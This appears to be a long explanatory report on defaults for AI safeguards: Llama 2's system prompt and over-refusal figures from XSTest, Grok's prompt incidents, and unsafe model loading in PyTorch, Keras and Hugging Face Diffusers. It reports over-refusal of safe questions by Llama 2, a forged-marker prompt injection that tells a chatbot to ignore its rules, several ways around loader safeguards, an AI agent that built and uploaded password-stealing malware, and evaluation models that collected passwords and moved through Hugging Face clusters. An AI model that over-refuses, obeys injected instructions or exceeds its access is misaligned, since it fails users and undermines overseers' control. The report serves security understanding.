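The same update strengthened a different safeguard. Llama 2 receives a conversation as a single string of text, in which special markers show where the developer's instructions begin and end and where the user's words begin. Meta's scripts joined the pieces into this string without checking whether the user had typed any markers.

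Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on these scripts. A customer types the marker that opens the developer's instructions, an order to ignore the shop's rules, and the marker that closes the instructions. The model receives the order in the same form as the shop's own instructions and cannot reliably tell them apart. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them.

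Meta warned that people had used forged markers to get around models' safeguards. It advised developers to strip the markers from anything a user typed, and updated its scripts to handle them. The update removed some of the model's default caution but made it harder for a customer to override the shop's instructions. It replaced one safeguard with another that protects against something different. The old prompt applied to everybody who ran the example code unaltered, including people with no ill intent and no other safeguard. The check on markers matters only when one person runs the model and somebody else types.

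The check also caused problems for some users. In *Error*, a bug report to a downstream project, users complained that the software was rejecting their prompts because of special markers they had not typed, which another program, Continue, was adding. One user got around this by emptying the list of forbidden markers. That is fairly harmless on one's own computer, where only the person entitled to give instructions could forge them, but on a public website it would let visitors forge instructions again.

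### Refusals with and without the prompt

*XSTest* is a set of 450 questions for measuring how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. The 250 safe questions contain words that also occur in dangerous ones, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). They fall into ten categories of 25 questions each, including figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in games. Röttger and colleagues wrote the 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for instance from killing a process to killing a person.

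The researchers gave all 450 test prompts to the largest Llama 2 chat model, with and without Meta's original system prompt, and set it to give the same answer every time. Three of them marked the answers, with two judgments on each. A full refusal gives the user no answer. A partial refusal mixes refusal with an answer, as when the model wrote that it could not promote harmful activities and then suggested pleasant ways to kill time at an airport. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and a smaller model from the French company Mistral.

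| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal | Unsafe questions: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral with a cautionary prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral without one | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

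Without the default prompt, Llama 2 fully answered 176 of the 250 safe questions, up from 101. On the unsafe questions, partial refusals rose from one to five, and the model never gave a full answer with or without the prompt. On these figures, Meta was right to remove the default, because the change gained 75 useful answers and added only four partial refusals, though some of those may have contained something harmful.

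Röttger and colleagues chose safe questions that were likely to trigger refusals, so 38 per cent is not the rate that ordinary users met, and it does not by itself refute Meta's figure of 0.05 per cent. Getting no full answers to 200 unsafe questions would be compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 per cent even if the questions were a random sample of dangerous requests, which they are not. Each question was also a single short sentence in English, so the test does not cover long conversations, where a user can gradually persuade a model to answer and the prompt may have helped more.

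The same edit could have made Mistral's model much less safe. With a cautionary prompt, the model fully answered seven of 200 unsafe questions. Without one it answered 128, and the answers included recipes for illegal drugs and detailed instructions for violent assault. Llama 2 had learned in training to refuse such requests, so its prompt was largely redundant, whereas Mistral's model relied mostly on the prompt to refuse them. A maintainer could not have told from the deleted lines alone which kind of model they belonged to. Finding out required someone to run the model with and without the prompt and read the answers.

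Röttger and colleagues, who also helped to get Meta's prompt removed, shared the unsafe answers with Mistral. The company then added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and created the cautionary prompt as an alternative.

Neither company found wording that worked consistently. With Meta's prompt, Llama 2 would not discuss questions that mentioned Hitler, and it called a question about how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful", perhaps because Meta had told it to look out for questions that made no sense. Without the prompt, it explained why Hitler invaded Poland but still refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers, saying this was not ethical. Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to words such as "kill" regardless of context, and that the prompts triggered this habit. They concluded that system prompts were a crude and inconsistent tool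 for the models they tested. They thought better-written prompts might do more, but that for the moment developers also needed other methods, such as further training or controls on the text as the model produces it. GPT-4 refused far fewer safe questions than Llama 2 and fully answered only one unsafe one, which suggests that a better balance was possible even then.

### Meta's later defaults

Meta told developers who dropped the prompt to keep using safety classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In December 2023 it released its own classifier, Llama Guard, as part of a collection of safety tools that Willison described in *Announcing Purple Llama*. A classifier can block an answer regardless of how the chat model responds to its instructions, but the developer has to install it, and the minimal code in the Llama 2 repository ran without one.

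The old prompt survives downstream as a setting. In Hugging Face's code for preparing Llama's input, `use_default_system_prompt` is `False` unless a developer changes it.

In later releases, Meta has mostly used system prompts for other purposes. According to *Llama 4 Prompt Format*, a lesson from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the code for the Llama 3 models added a system message by default, but the code for Llama 4 does not. pcuenq's *Update chat template* allowed a system prompt for Llama 3.2's image-reading models, but only one that the user supplies. Meta merged the change but advised users to supply one only if the model needed instructions for using tools.

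Llama Stack, Meta's kit for building applications, did have a default prompt for some of these models. In *update the default system prompt for 3.2/3.3 models*, the contributor ehhuang complained that the old prompt made models call tools, such as web search, too readily. In a test of 20 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of factual puzzles, the model with the old prompt got four right. The test was small, but most changes of wording are tested less.

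For Llama 4, Meta published a suggested prompt that developers could use to make the model less cautious, almost the reverse of the 2023 prompt's purpose. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of it, recommends the text for reducing false refusals and "preachy" language.

### Grok's unreviewed changes

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk. It runs on xAI's computers, and people use it through xAI's website and X, Musk's social network. Developers could delete Meta's prompt, but Grok's users can't change xAI's. In early 2025 they could read it, because xAI did not stop Grok from disclosing it.

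In February 2025 some users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, said an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin wrote that, in his opinion, the system was working as it should.

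Openness allowed people outside the company to catch the change, but only after it had taken effect. One employee had been able to alter what Grok told all its users about the company's owner without a second person's approval, which is less review than PyTorch requires for a small change to its code.

Early on 14 May somebody changed the prompt again. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a picture of a dog and a baseball player. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

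The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also said it would prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can verify that the prompts are published, but they must rely on the company's account of its internal checks.

A company can also change a chatbot's answers without changing its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or adjusted it in some other way. When somebody asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The prompt may not have caused the incident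 in May either. The circulated text of the offending instruction came from Grok and may be fabricated, and some people suspected that the instruction had reached the model through an attached tool instead of the prompt.

### July 2025 in the public repository

On 8 July the Grok account on X began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself MechaHitler. Grok's prompt was public by then, and two days later the best guess in Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* was that two recent instructions in it had caused the posts. One was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other was that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them well.

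xAI's own account, published on 12 July, blamed different lines. The company had removed and varied parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. It settled on three, including one which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Willison found that the line about giving offence had never appeared in the public repository. An experienced reader had used the repository for exactly the purpose xAI intended, and had been studying the wrong text.

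Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt at all, since small wording changes do not push other companies' models into Nazism. This fits the finding by Röttger and colleagues two years earlier that deleting a prompt barely affected Llama 2's answers to dangerous questions but greatly changed Mistral's. If a few lines about tone could push Grok into Nazism, its training had left it with little resistance, and better review of the prompt would not have fixed that.

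The repository was more useful the following week, when xAI published corrections for two faults in Grok 4, its newest model. Grok 4 had no surname, so when somebody asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and repeated them. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI explained both faults, and Willison (2025) linked to the changes. In one, xAI told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, it told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Anyone could compare the old and new wording and try the questions again.

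### Whether xAI kept it current

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds for developers who build on its models. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that xAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, were the only companies it compared that published their system prompts.

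But xAI's updates had slowed. Its GitHub page that autumn showed no update since 2 September and 25 pull requests waiting. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, listed the latest change as six months old and showed no pull requests in the previous 30 days, though it still described the project as "actively updated".

The repository was therefore probably not being kept current in the first half of 2026, since xAI made several edits in July 2025 alone and is unlikely to have then left every prompt unchanged for six months. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI's repository. In July xAI released the code of its coding agent, including the system prompts, according to Willison's *13 posts tagged “xai”*. It released everything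 in a single commit, so readers can see the prompts' wording but not how it changed.

### Code that users run and text that a company runs

Merging a change has different effects in Meta's repository and xAI's, although GitHub presents the two in much the same way. When Meta merged pull request 626, everyone who downloaded the example code afterwards ran it without the cautious prompt. If xAI merged a change to its public prompts, Grok would stay the same until an employee also changed the text on the company's servers. xAI allows others to copy and modify its prompts under the AGPL, an open-source licence, so an unhappy user can make a fork, but changes to the fork don't affect Grok.

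Researchers could also run Llama 2 with and without its prompt while holding everything else constant, which let them measure the effect of that decision. People outside xAI can ask Grok the same question on two days and compare the answers, but they can't tell whether the company changed the prompt, the model or both. They can also ask Grok for its prompt and check the reply against the repository, though the reply may be incomplete or invented.

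Central control makes repairs faster. xAI could restore the earlier prompt for every user at once, while Meta's changes reached only people who updated their copies. If pull request 626 had been a mistake, Meta could not have restored the default system prompt in programs that other people were already running.

Anyone who runs Llama can choose its system prompt, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that Meta did not disclose the system prompt in its own hosted service. Even Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools and don't cover its API.

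A company could publish one system prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that the law already punishes companies for explicit lies, and that protecting whistleblowers would help expose them. This is a reasonable answer to fraud but a weaker one to neglect, because an employee who forgets to copy a file to GitHub hasn't lied and has given a whistleblower little to report. xAI was still updating the repository by hand in July 2025, and Willison suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically when Grok starts using it.

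## Safe loading of model files in PyTorch

A downloaded model file can do damage while the computer is opening it, before system prompts or image filters take effect. PyTorch has had a safeguard against this since 2022, but users had to turn it on themselves. In January 2025 the maintainers turned it on by default, knowing that this would break working programs.

### Why opening a file can run code

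A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. PyTorch keeps them in tables called tensors. Programmers save the weights to a file, often called a checkpoint, with `torch.save` and read them back with `torch.load`. Both functions use Python's built-in pickle module, which can store almost any Python object.

A pickle file is a small program, a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions import a Python function by name and others call it, with arguments that also come from the file. A programmer who creates a new kind of tensor can use this, for example, to have Python call a custom function that rebuilds it. But pickle doesn't limit which functions a file may name. An attacker can name one that runs commands on the operating system, and Python will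 call it before `torch.load` has finished. The attacker can put a working model in the same file, so the victim may notice nothing.

People have warned about this publicly since 2011, and attackers do use it. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give a stranger remote control of the computer. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 91 malicious models while monitoring the site for three months. That is very few for a site with about two million models, but opening just one of them on a company's server could let an attacker steal the company's passwords.

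### The restricted mode of 2022

Most model files need only a small part of what pickle can do. PyTorch recommends saving only a model's state dict, a dictionary that pairs the name of each tensor with its contents, and getting the model's code from somewhere else. Rebuilding a dictionary of tensors requires only a few types of object.

Pull request 86812 used this fact to make loading safer. It added an argument to `torch.load`:

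```
torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

With this setting, PyTorch follows the file's instructions with its own interpreter, which can't import anything. When the file names a class or function, the interpreter checks the name against a fixed list and stops with an error if it isn't there. The first list covered numbers, text, lists, dictionaries, tensors and a few related PyTorch types, according to the commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*. The list also has to include PyTorch's functions for rebuilding tensors, because a file stores each tensor as a call to one of them. The file can therefore still make the interpreter run code, but only code the maintainers have chosen.

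The new mode was off by default. The commit message links the change to issue 52596, an earlier request about the danger of pickle, and describes the issue as addressed only "to some extent". It gives no reason for leaving the mode off, but the reason was probably to avoid breaking existing programs, since many broke later. Anyone running other people's programs could set an environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, to force the restricted mode on every call without editing code. This would have been very useful to administrators who already worried about pickle, but while the default was unrestricted, people who had simply copied `torch.load("model.pt")` from a tutorial were still vulnerable.

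### Changing the default

For two releases before the change, starting with version 2.4, PyTorch printed a long warning when a program called `torch.load` without choosing a mode. The message said that a hostile file could run code and that a future release would switch the default. DeepSpeed, a library for training very large models, quotes the warning in *Add explicit parameters for torch.load*. Developers could stop the warning by choosing either mode, so a developer who only wanted to silence it could write `weights_only=False`, which also exempted the program from the coming change.

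The maintainers switched the default in pull request 137602. The developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change* in November 2024. It would apply first to the nightly development builds and then to version 2.6. The main reason was that pickle is "inherently unsafe". The announcement also cited a recent incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, where an intern had attacked the training of large models, partly by hiding code in checkpoints.

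The usual advice to open only files from people you trust would not have helped the intern's colleagues, who presumably trusted files from inside their own company. A safe default protects them even when they trust the source of a file.

The announcement also explained which files would still load. Plain state dicts would load as before. Files that stored a whole model object, a practice PyTorch already advised against, would fail, and the announcement told their owners to set `weights_only=False`. Files with other contents, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, would fail until the user added the missing types to the allowed list. Developers could use a tool called TorchFix to find the calls they needed to check, and anyone who had problems could tag mikaylagawarecki in a bug report.

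Users affected by the change see an error message, reproduced in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. It names the class or function that the loader blocked, so it tells them much more than Diffusers users learned from a black rectangle. It then gives two ways to load the file. The first is to set `weights_only` to `False`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, so the user should do it only with a trusted file. The second is to allow the blocked name and keep the restrictions on everything else. Unfortunately, PyTorch lists this much safer option second, and a user in a hurry will probably take the first.

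PyTorch also added an environment variable that restores the old behaviour, but made it weaker than the one from 2022. The 2022 variable forces the restricted mode even on calls that specify the unrestricted one. The new variable affects only calls that don't specify a mode, so a developer who has written `weights_only=True` keeps the protection even if a user sets the variable.

Version 2.6 came out on 29 January 2025, more than two years after the restricted mode first appeared. PyTorch later tightened another default. From version 2.11, its function for downloading a model's code from GitHub asks for confirmation before running code from an unfamiliar source, according to the PyTorch release notes. Earlier versions only printed a warning.

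### What downstream projects did

Kellas and colleagues estimated how many models the new default would block. They took the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files and had at least 1,000 downloads a month, and managed to analyse 1,426 of them. Of these, 219 (15.4 per cent) had at least one file that used a class or function missing from PyTorch's list. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

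The sample leaves out repositories that also offer a safer format, so 15.4 per cent overstates how often an ordinary user would see the error. Across the 219 repositories, the researchers found only 36 different forbidden names, many from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, so most of the refusals are probably false positives.

Nobody seems to have counted how many projects adopted the safe mode and how many turned it off. The language-processing library flair explicitly loads its models in the unrestricted mode because they need names that the safe mode doesn't allow. Kellas and colleagues attribute decisions of this kind to convenience and pressure from users. For fairseq, an older toolkit for language models, vviitani-amd proposed writing `weights_only=False` into the code so that it would work as it had before PyTorch 2.6.

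Other projects, by contrast, have moved toward the restricted mode. In 2026 ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained models, switched its remaining `torch.load()` calls to that mode (*Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*). It still loads files without restrictions on PyTorch versions too old to have the setting. PyTorch Geometric, a library for data shaped like networks, is phasing out its built-in fallback to the unrestricted mode, so callers will have to choose a mode themselves. Such a fallback is risky because, if it runs after the restricted loader has refused a file, it opens the files that the loader was meant to stop.

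Setting `weights_only=False` is often low-risk when developers load their own files, such as a checkpoint from which they want to resume training. The risk is greater when the setting is inside a library, because the library's function will open any file its users pass to it, including files the developer never saw.

PyTorch Lightning, a library built on PyTorch that handles the routine parts of training a model, had to decide how to apply the new default. In August 2025 the contributor matsumotosan (2025) opened a pull request for this and asked the maintainer Borda how users should resume training from an old checkpoint. One option was to add a `weights_only` argument to every training method. Another was to use the restricted mode everywhere and tell users who wanted the old behaviour to set PyTorch's environment variable. Borda thought the first was cleaner but preferred the second, because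 the first meant "so many new arguments for a marginal use".

The second option is simpler to maintain but less safe. The environment variable turns off safe loading for every call in the program that hasn't specified a mode, so a user who sets it to open their own checkpoint also loses protection against other people's checkpoints. The project added the arguments and left the default to PyTorch, according to the PyTorch Lightning changelog.

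The pull request was merged on 7 November 2025. Three weeks later, developers of Anemoi, weather-forecasting software from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, found that they had to set `weights_only=False` when loading a checkpoint. The owner of a template for new Lightning projects made the same change on the same day. Anyone who loads a checkpoint through Anemoi or the template may therefore be loading it without the safe mode, which PyTorch had made the default in version 2.6 and Lightning had passed on to its users.

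Some of this pressure arises because PyTorch has one list for everybody. Kellas and colleagues built a loader, PickleBall, that reads the source code of the library that made a model and works out which names the model's files need. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it loaded 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones and blocked all the malicious ones. The best existing loader opened 22 per cent fewer of the harmless models. Some users would still want an off switch, because PickleBall fails to load about one harmless model in five. An attacker might also do harm using only permitted functions.

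### The unsafe call in Transformers

The new default protects only people who use PyTorch 2.6 or later. A call to `torch.load` that doesn't specify a mode is restricted on version 2.6 but unrestricted on 2.5. Libraries that support both old and new versions can easily get this wrong, as Hugging Face did in Transformers.

Transformers saves the state of the random number generator to a file so that paused training can resume exactly where it stopped. One `torch.load` call read this file without setting `weights_only=True`. The call was inside a helper named `safe_globals`, which temporarily adds names to PyTorch's allowed list. In PyTorch versions before 2.6, the helper did nothing and loading was unrestricted by default, so a malicious file could run code. According to Transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, every other `torch.load` call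 in the same source file was already safe.

A reviewer could have seen the word "safe" in that line and not checked further. The call would also have behaved safely if the reviewer had tried it with a recent version of PyTorch. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in January 2026 by adding the missing argument. The first fixed version was 5.0.0rc3, a preview of version 5, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-1839*. The security advisory followed on 7 April and rated the flaw as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

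### Two flaws in the restricted mode

On 18 April 2025, PyTorch users learned that a malicious file could run code even in the restricted mode, `weights_only=True`. Ji'an Zhou had found the flaw, CVE-2025-32434. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates it as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. Zhou pointed out that people chose the restricted mode because they knew that loading files without it was unsafe.

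The flaw came from an old file format based on tar, a common way of packing files together. PyTorch could still open these files but had no restricted way of doing so. If a user asked for restricted loading of such a file, PyTorch loaded it without restrictions, as Alexander Lent explained on Red Hat's bug tracker. The fix makes PyTorch refuse these files in restricted mode. A reviewer could have checked every line of the new interpreter and missed the flaw, because the old format bypassed the interpreter.

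Version 2.6 both fixed the vulnerability and changed the default. The advisory came about 11 weeks after the release, so users who upgraded in January were protected before they heard of the problem. But those who stayed on 2.5 because the new default broke their files remained vulnerable. The more careful among them may have set `weights_only=True` everywhere and believed that this gave them the same protection without upgrading. Releasing a security fix together with a change that breaks users' files gives some of them a reason not to install the fix.

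Some users wanted to fix the flaw without upgrading, and in 2025 one asked on PyTorch's developer forum whether copying a particular change into version 2.1.2 would be enough. That change blocks a different format, TorchScript, from the same loading function, whereas the advisory links to the commit that fixed the flaw in loading tar files. Copying only the TorchScript change would probably have left the reported flaw in place. The advisory, last updated in February 2026, still lists 2.1.2 as affected and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version, so it offers no official fix other than upgrading.

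Zhou found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in the restricted interpreter itself, which did not properly check some of a file's instructions or whether the amount of data the file declared matched what it contained. A hostile file could therefore corrupt memory and potentially run code, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). The advisory was published on 27 January 2026 with a severity score of 8.8. Version 2.10, released six days earlier, fixes the flaw.

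| PyTorch version | Loading when the user sets nothing | Which of the two flaws affect the restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.3 | Unrestricted | Both |
| 2.4 and 2.5 | Unrestricted, with a warning | Both |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | Restricted | Memory corruption |
| 2.10 onwards | Restricted | Neither |

Many people don't choose which version of PyTorch they use. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, packages PyTorch for its users and keeps old versions for years. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the versions in two of its releases, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable.

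The maintainers' description of the safeguard has become more cautious. In the security policy for version 2.6, PyTorch called the restricted mode "secure to our knowledge", though with a much larger attack surface than the safetensors format. In October 2025, three months before the second advisory, the maintainers added a list of limits to the documentation page *Serialization semantics*. According to the list, the mode does not stop a file from crashing the program or tying up the computer, and memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also load cleanly and cause corruption afterwards, when the user's program works with the strange objects from the file.

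The maintainers still issued an advisory for the memory flaw instead of treating it as a known limitation. Their policy holds users responsible for opening a hostile file in unrestricted mode, but treats a failure of restricted mode as a bug in PyTorch, which the maintainers fix. This division is sensible, but it depends on restricted mode being practical enough for people to leave on.

### What safetensors changes

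Hugging Face took a different approach in September 2022 with safetensors, a file format that contains no instructions to restrict. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), the file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which is structured text that gives each tensor's name and data type. The rest of the file is numbers. A program that reads the file copies these numbers into tables and never calls a function named in the file.

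The drawback is that a safetensors file can't describe the model's design, so the user needs matching code from a library. For models with a new design, that code often comes from the model's publisher, and a separate setting, `trust_remote_code`, controls whether it runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks of running it. A safetensors file is no safer than a pickle if the user also runs a hostile Python script that comes with it.

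To speed up adoption, Hugging Face built a tool that converts a repository's PyTorch files and submits the result as a pull request. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository. By August 2024 the tool had produced more than 43,000 pull requests. Casey and colleagues found that 83.5 per cent of them were still open and 13.9 per cent had been merged. Among those where Hugging Face staff had requested the conversion, 93 per cent had been merged.

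The researchers suggest that other developers either distrust the tool or don't want to use it. Many may never have looked, but distrust would also be reasonable, because a model's owner receives a very large file of numbers from a bot, at a stranger's request, and can't check it by reading it. In the few pull requests with a real discussion, people mostly wanted to know whether the converted model still worked, and some reported files that were corrupt or gave worse results. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because it opened the old files with `torch.load`.

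Even a successful conversion to safetensors usually left the old file in place. Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. Of those that adopted the format, 98.7 per cent kept their PyTorch files. Keeping these files prevents old programs from breaking, but a program that loads the old file is still loading a pickle. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads.

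Safetensors files also load faster, which has probably helped their adoption more than the security argument has. In one discussion that Casey and colleagues quote, a developer told a skeptic that the point was speed more than precaution. A restricted loader has no similar benefit that users notice when it works, and they lose time when it refuses a harmless file.

### Keras and its safe mode

Keras, Google's library for building neural networks, is designed to be both safe and convenient. Its files describe the whole model in structured text, and a setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, blocks files that contain Python code. In 2025 Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it. First, a file could name functions from outside Keras, and Keras would call them (CVE-2025-1550). Version 3.9 fixed this by restricting files to a list of trusted modules. The researchers then misused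 functions inside Keras itself, including one that turns safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906 and the related CVE-2025-8747), and the Keras developers tightened the checks again.

The third flaw resembled PyTorch's tar problem. When a user requested safe mode for a file in an older format, Keras ignored the request without a warning (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team did not consider this something to fix. It told the researchers that it would no longer "treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but that the Keras team might disagree. The researchers then reported the flaw to the maintainers on GitHub, who accepted the report and extended safe mode to the old format in version 3.11.3.

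Digregorio and colleagues also asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running various pieces of code. Turning on `safe_mode` raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number who worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. Turning on `weights_only` raised average comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The survey was small, and the researchers had told people that the PyTorch option required them to get the model's code separately, which may have worried some. The names probably mattered too. "Weights only" describes what the loader accepts, while "safe mode" suggests that loading is safe. Google's security team conceded to the researchers that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

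## The remote code switch in Hugging Face libraries and vLLM

Even a model saved as safetensors needs code to run it. Transformers and Diffusers include that code for many designs, but new ones often come out before the maintainers have reviewed and merged support for them. In the meantime, a publisher can put a Python file next to the weights on Hugging Face and name it in the model's configuration. The library downloads and runs the file, so people can use the model on the day it comes out, but they also run anything else the publisher put in the file.

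Users allow custom code to run by turning on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. It is off by default in both libraries and in vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models on their servers. With the setting off, Diffusers should stop when it finds custom code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a report for the security company Zafran, reproduces the error message, which contains a link to the file for the user to inspect and a request to set `trust_remote_code=True`. Most people who only want to generate an image will not inspect several hundred lines of Python before changing the setting.

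The setting is also less selective than PyTorch's `weights_only`, which lets most harmless files load. A model that depends on custom code doesn't load until the user agrees to run that code.

The setting is off by default because anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and publish a model. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, which would run on the computer of anyone who loaded the model with the setting on, before any weights loaded. The agent tested the program on its own machine and so published its own database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the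 account's repositories that day, and JFrog, the security company that found them, saw no sign of a real victim.

Leaving the setting off protects people only if it applies to every way a library can load code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways that Diffusers, vLLM and Transformers could load code even with the setting off.

### How Diffusers missed custom code

Diffusers loads a model with the function `from_pretrained`, which used to work in two stages. In the first, it fetched the model's configuration, looked for custom code and, if it found any, checked whether the user had consented. It then downloaded the rest of the files. In the second stage, it searched the downloaded files for custom code again and ran what it found. The two stages used slightly different rules for finding custom code, so any code that only the second stage found ran without consent.

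One difference between the stages came from how Python turns a missing value into text. A user can name a custom pipeline when loading a model. If the user did not, the value was `None`, and the second stage added ".py" to it and looked for a file called `None.py`. The first stage did not look for that file, so a publisher could get code past the check by putting it in a file with that name, and the pipeline would still generate images normally.

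Zaban and Shani also found that the library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, each of which took the newest version. In their tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds between the requests to swap in a hostile version. An attacker could not reliably target a chosen victim this way, but the owner of a popular model could repeatedly swap and restore the files, and would eventually deliver the hostile version to some of the people downloading the model.

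OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three more variants, reported by another researcher, Vancir. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. Diffusers searched the model's repository for custom code but ran the custom code from the pipeline's repository. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers had nothing to download and skipped the first stage, which included the consent check.

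Loading a model from a local folder is an ordinary feature, and a reviewer who read the download function would have found a sensible check there. To see the problem, the reviewer had to look for other parts of the library that could load code without calling that function.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) notes that Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, and many of those copies run on company servers that hold passwords for other systems. Hugging Face suffered an attack of this general kind in July 2026. A malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and the intruders, which OpenAI later identified as its own models in an evaluation, collected passwords and moved into several internal clusters. They got in through dataset processing, not through the Diffusers flaws. Zaban and Shani think the underlying mistake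 was the same in both cases, with software treating downloaded material as passive data when it could run code.

They reported the two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 0.38.0 on 30 April. In pull request 13448, the maintainers moved the consent check into the function that fetches every custom module, whether from the user's disk or the internet. OSV calls this function "the actual chokepoint for every dynamic module load".

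The maintainers had to change other files too. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-45804*, the repair made two separate loaders pass on the user's setting. A central check works only if all the code that leads to it passes this setting correctly. The maintainers later changed `from_pretrained` to choose one version of a repository at the start, which should close the gap between the two requests. That change is in the notes for version 0.41.0, released on 6 October.

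### The October 2026 repair

Three weeks later, on 27 October, Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.42.1 with the security advisory GHSA-4prv-5hj7-c2xr, fixing another way to bypass the setting. The flaw was in how the library works out where each part of a model comes from.

A pipeline has several components, such as one that reads the prompt and one that turns the model's numbers into pixels. The configuration lists each component as a pair of names, a library and a class (a template for building an object) inside it, such as Transformers and one of its text models. `from_pretrained` finds the library, looks up the class and builds the component. The publisher writes these names, so the loader must check that a name presented as an installed library refers to one.

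The release notes, as copied by Releasebot, do not describe the attack. Most likely, a publisher could choose a library name that led the loader to other code, which the loader then treated as already installed. Code loaded this way would bypass the check that the maintainers had centralised in April, because they had put that check where Diffusers loads custom modules. In version 0.42.1, they changed how three loading paths resolve the library name and added a clearer error for a class that isn't where the configuration places it.

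The repair was released four days after version 0.42.0, but the notes do not give the date the flaw was reported, so the speed of the response cannot be determined from them. The call to upgrade in the notes is addressed to "all users on 0.42.0", with no mention of older versions. If the flaw was introduced in 0.42.0, users who had not yet upgraded to that version were unaffected. If it is older, the four days are only the time between the two releases.

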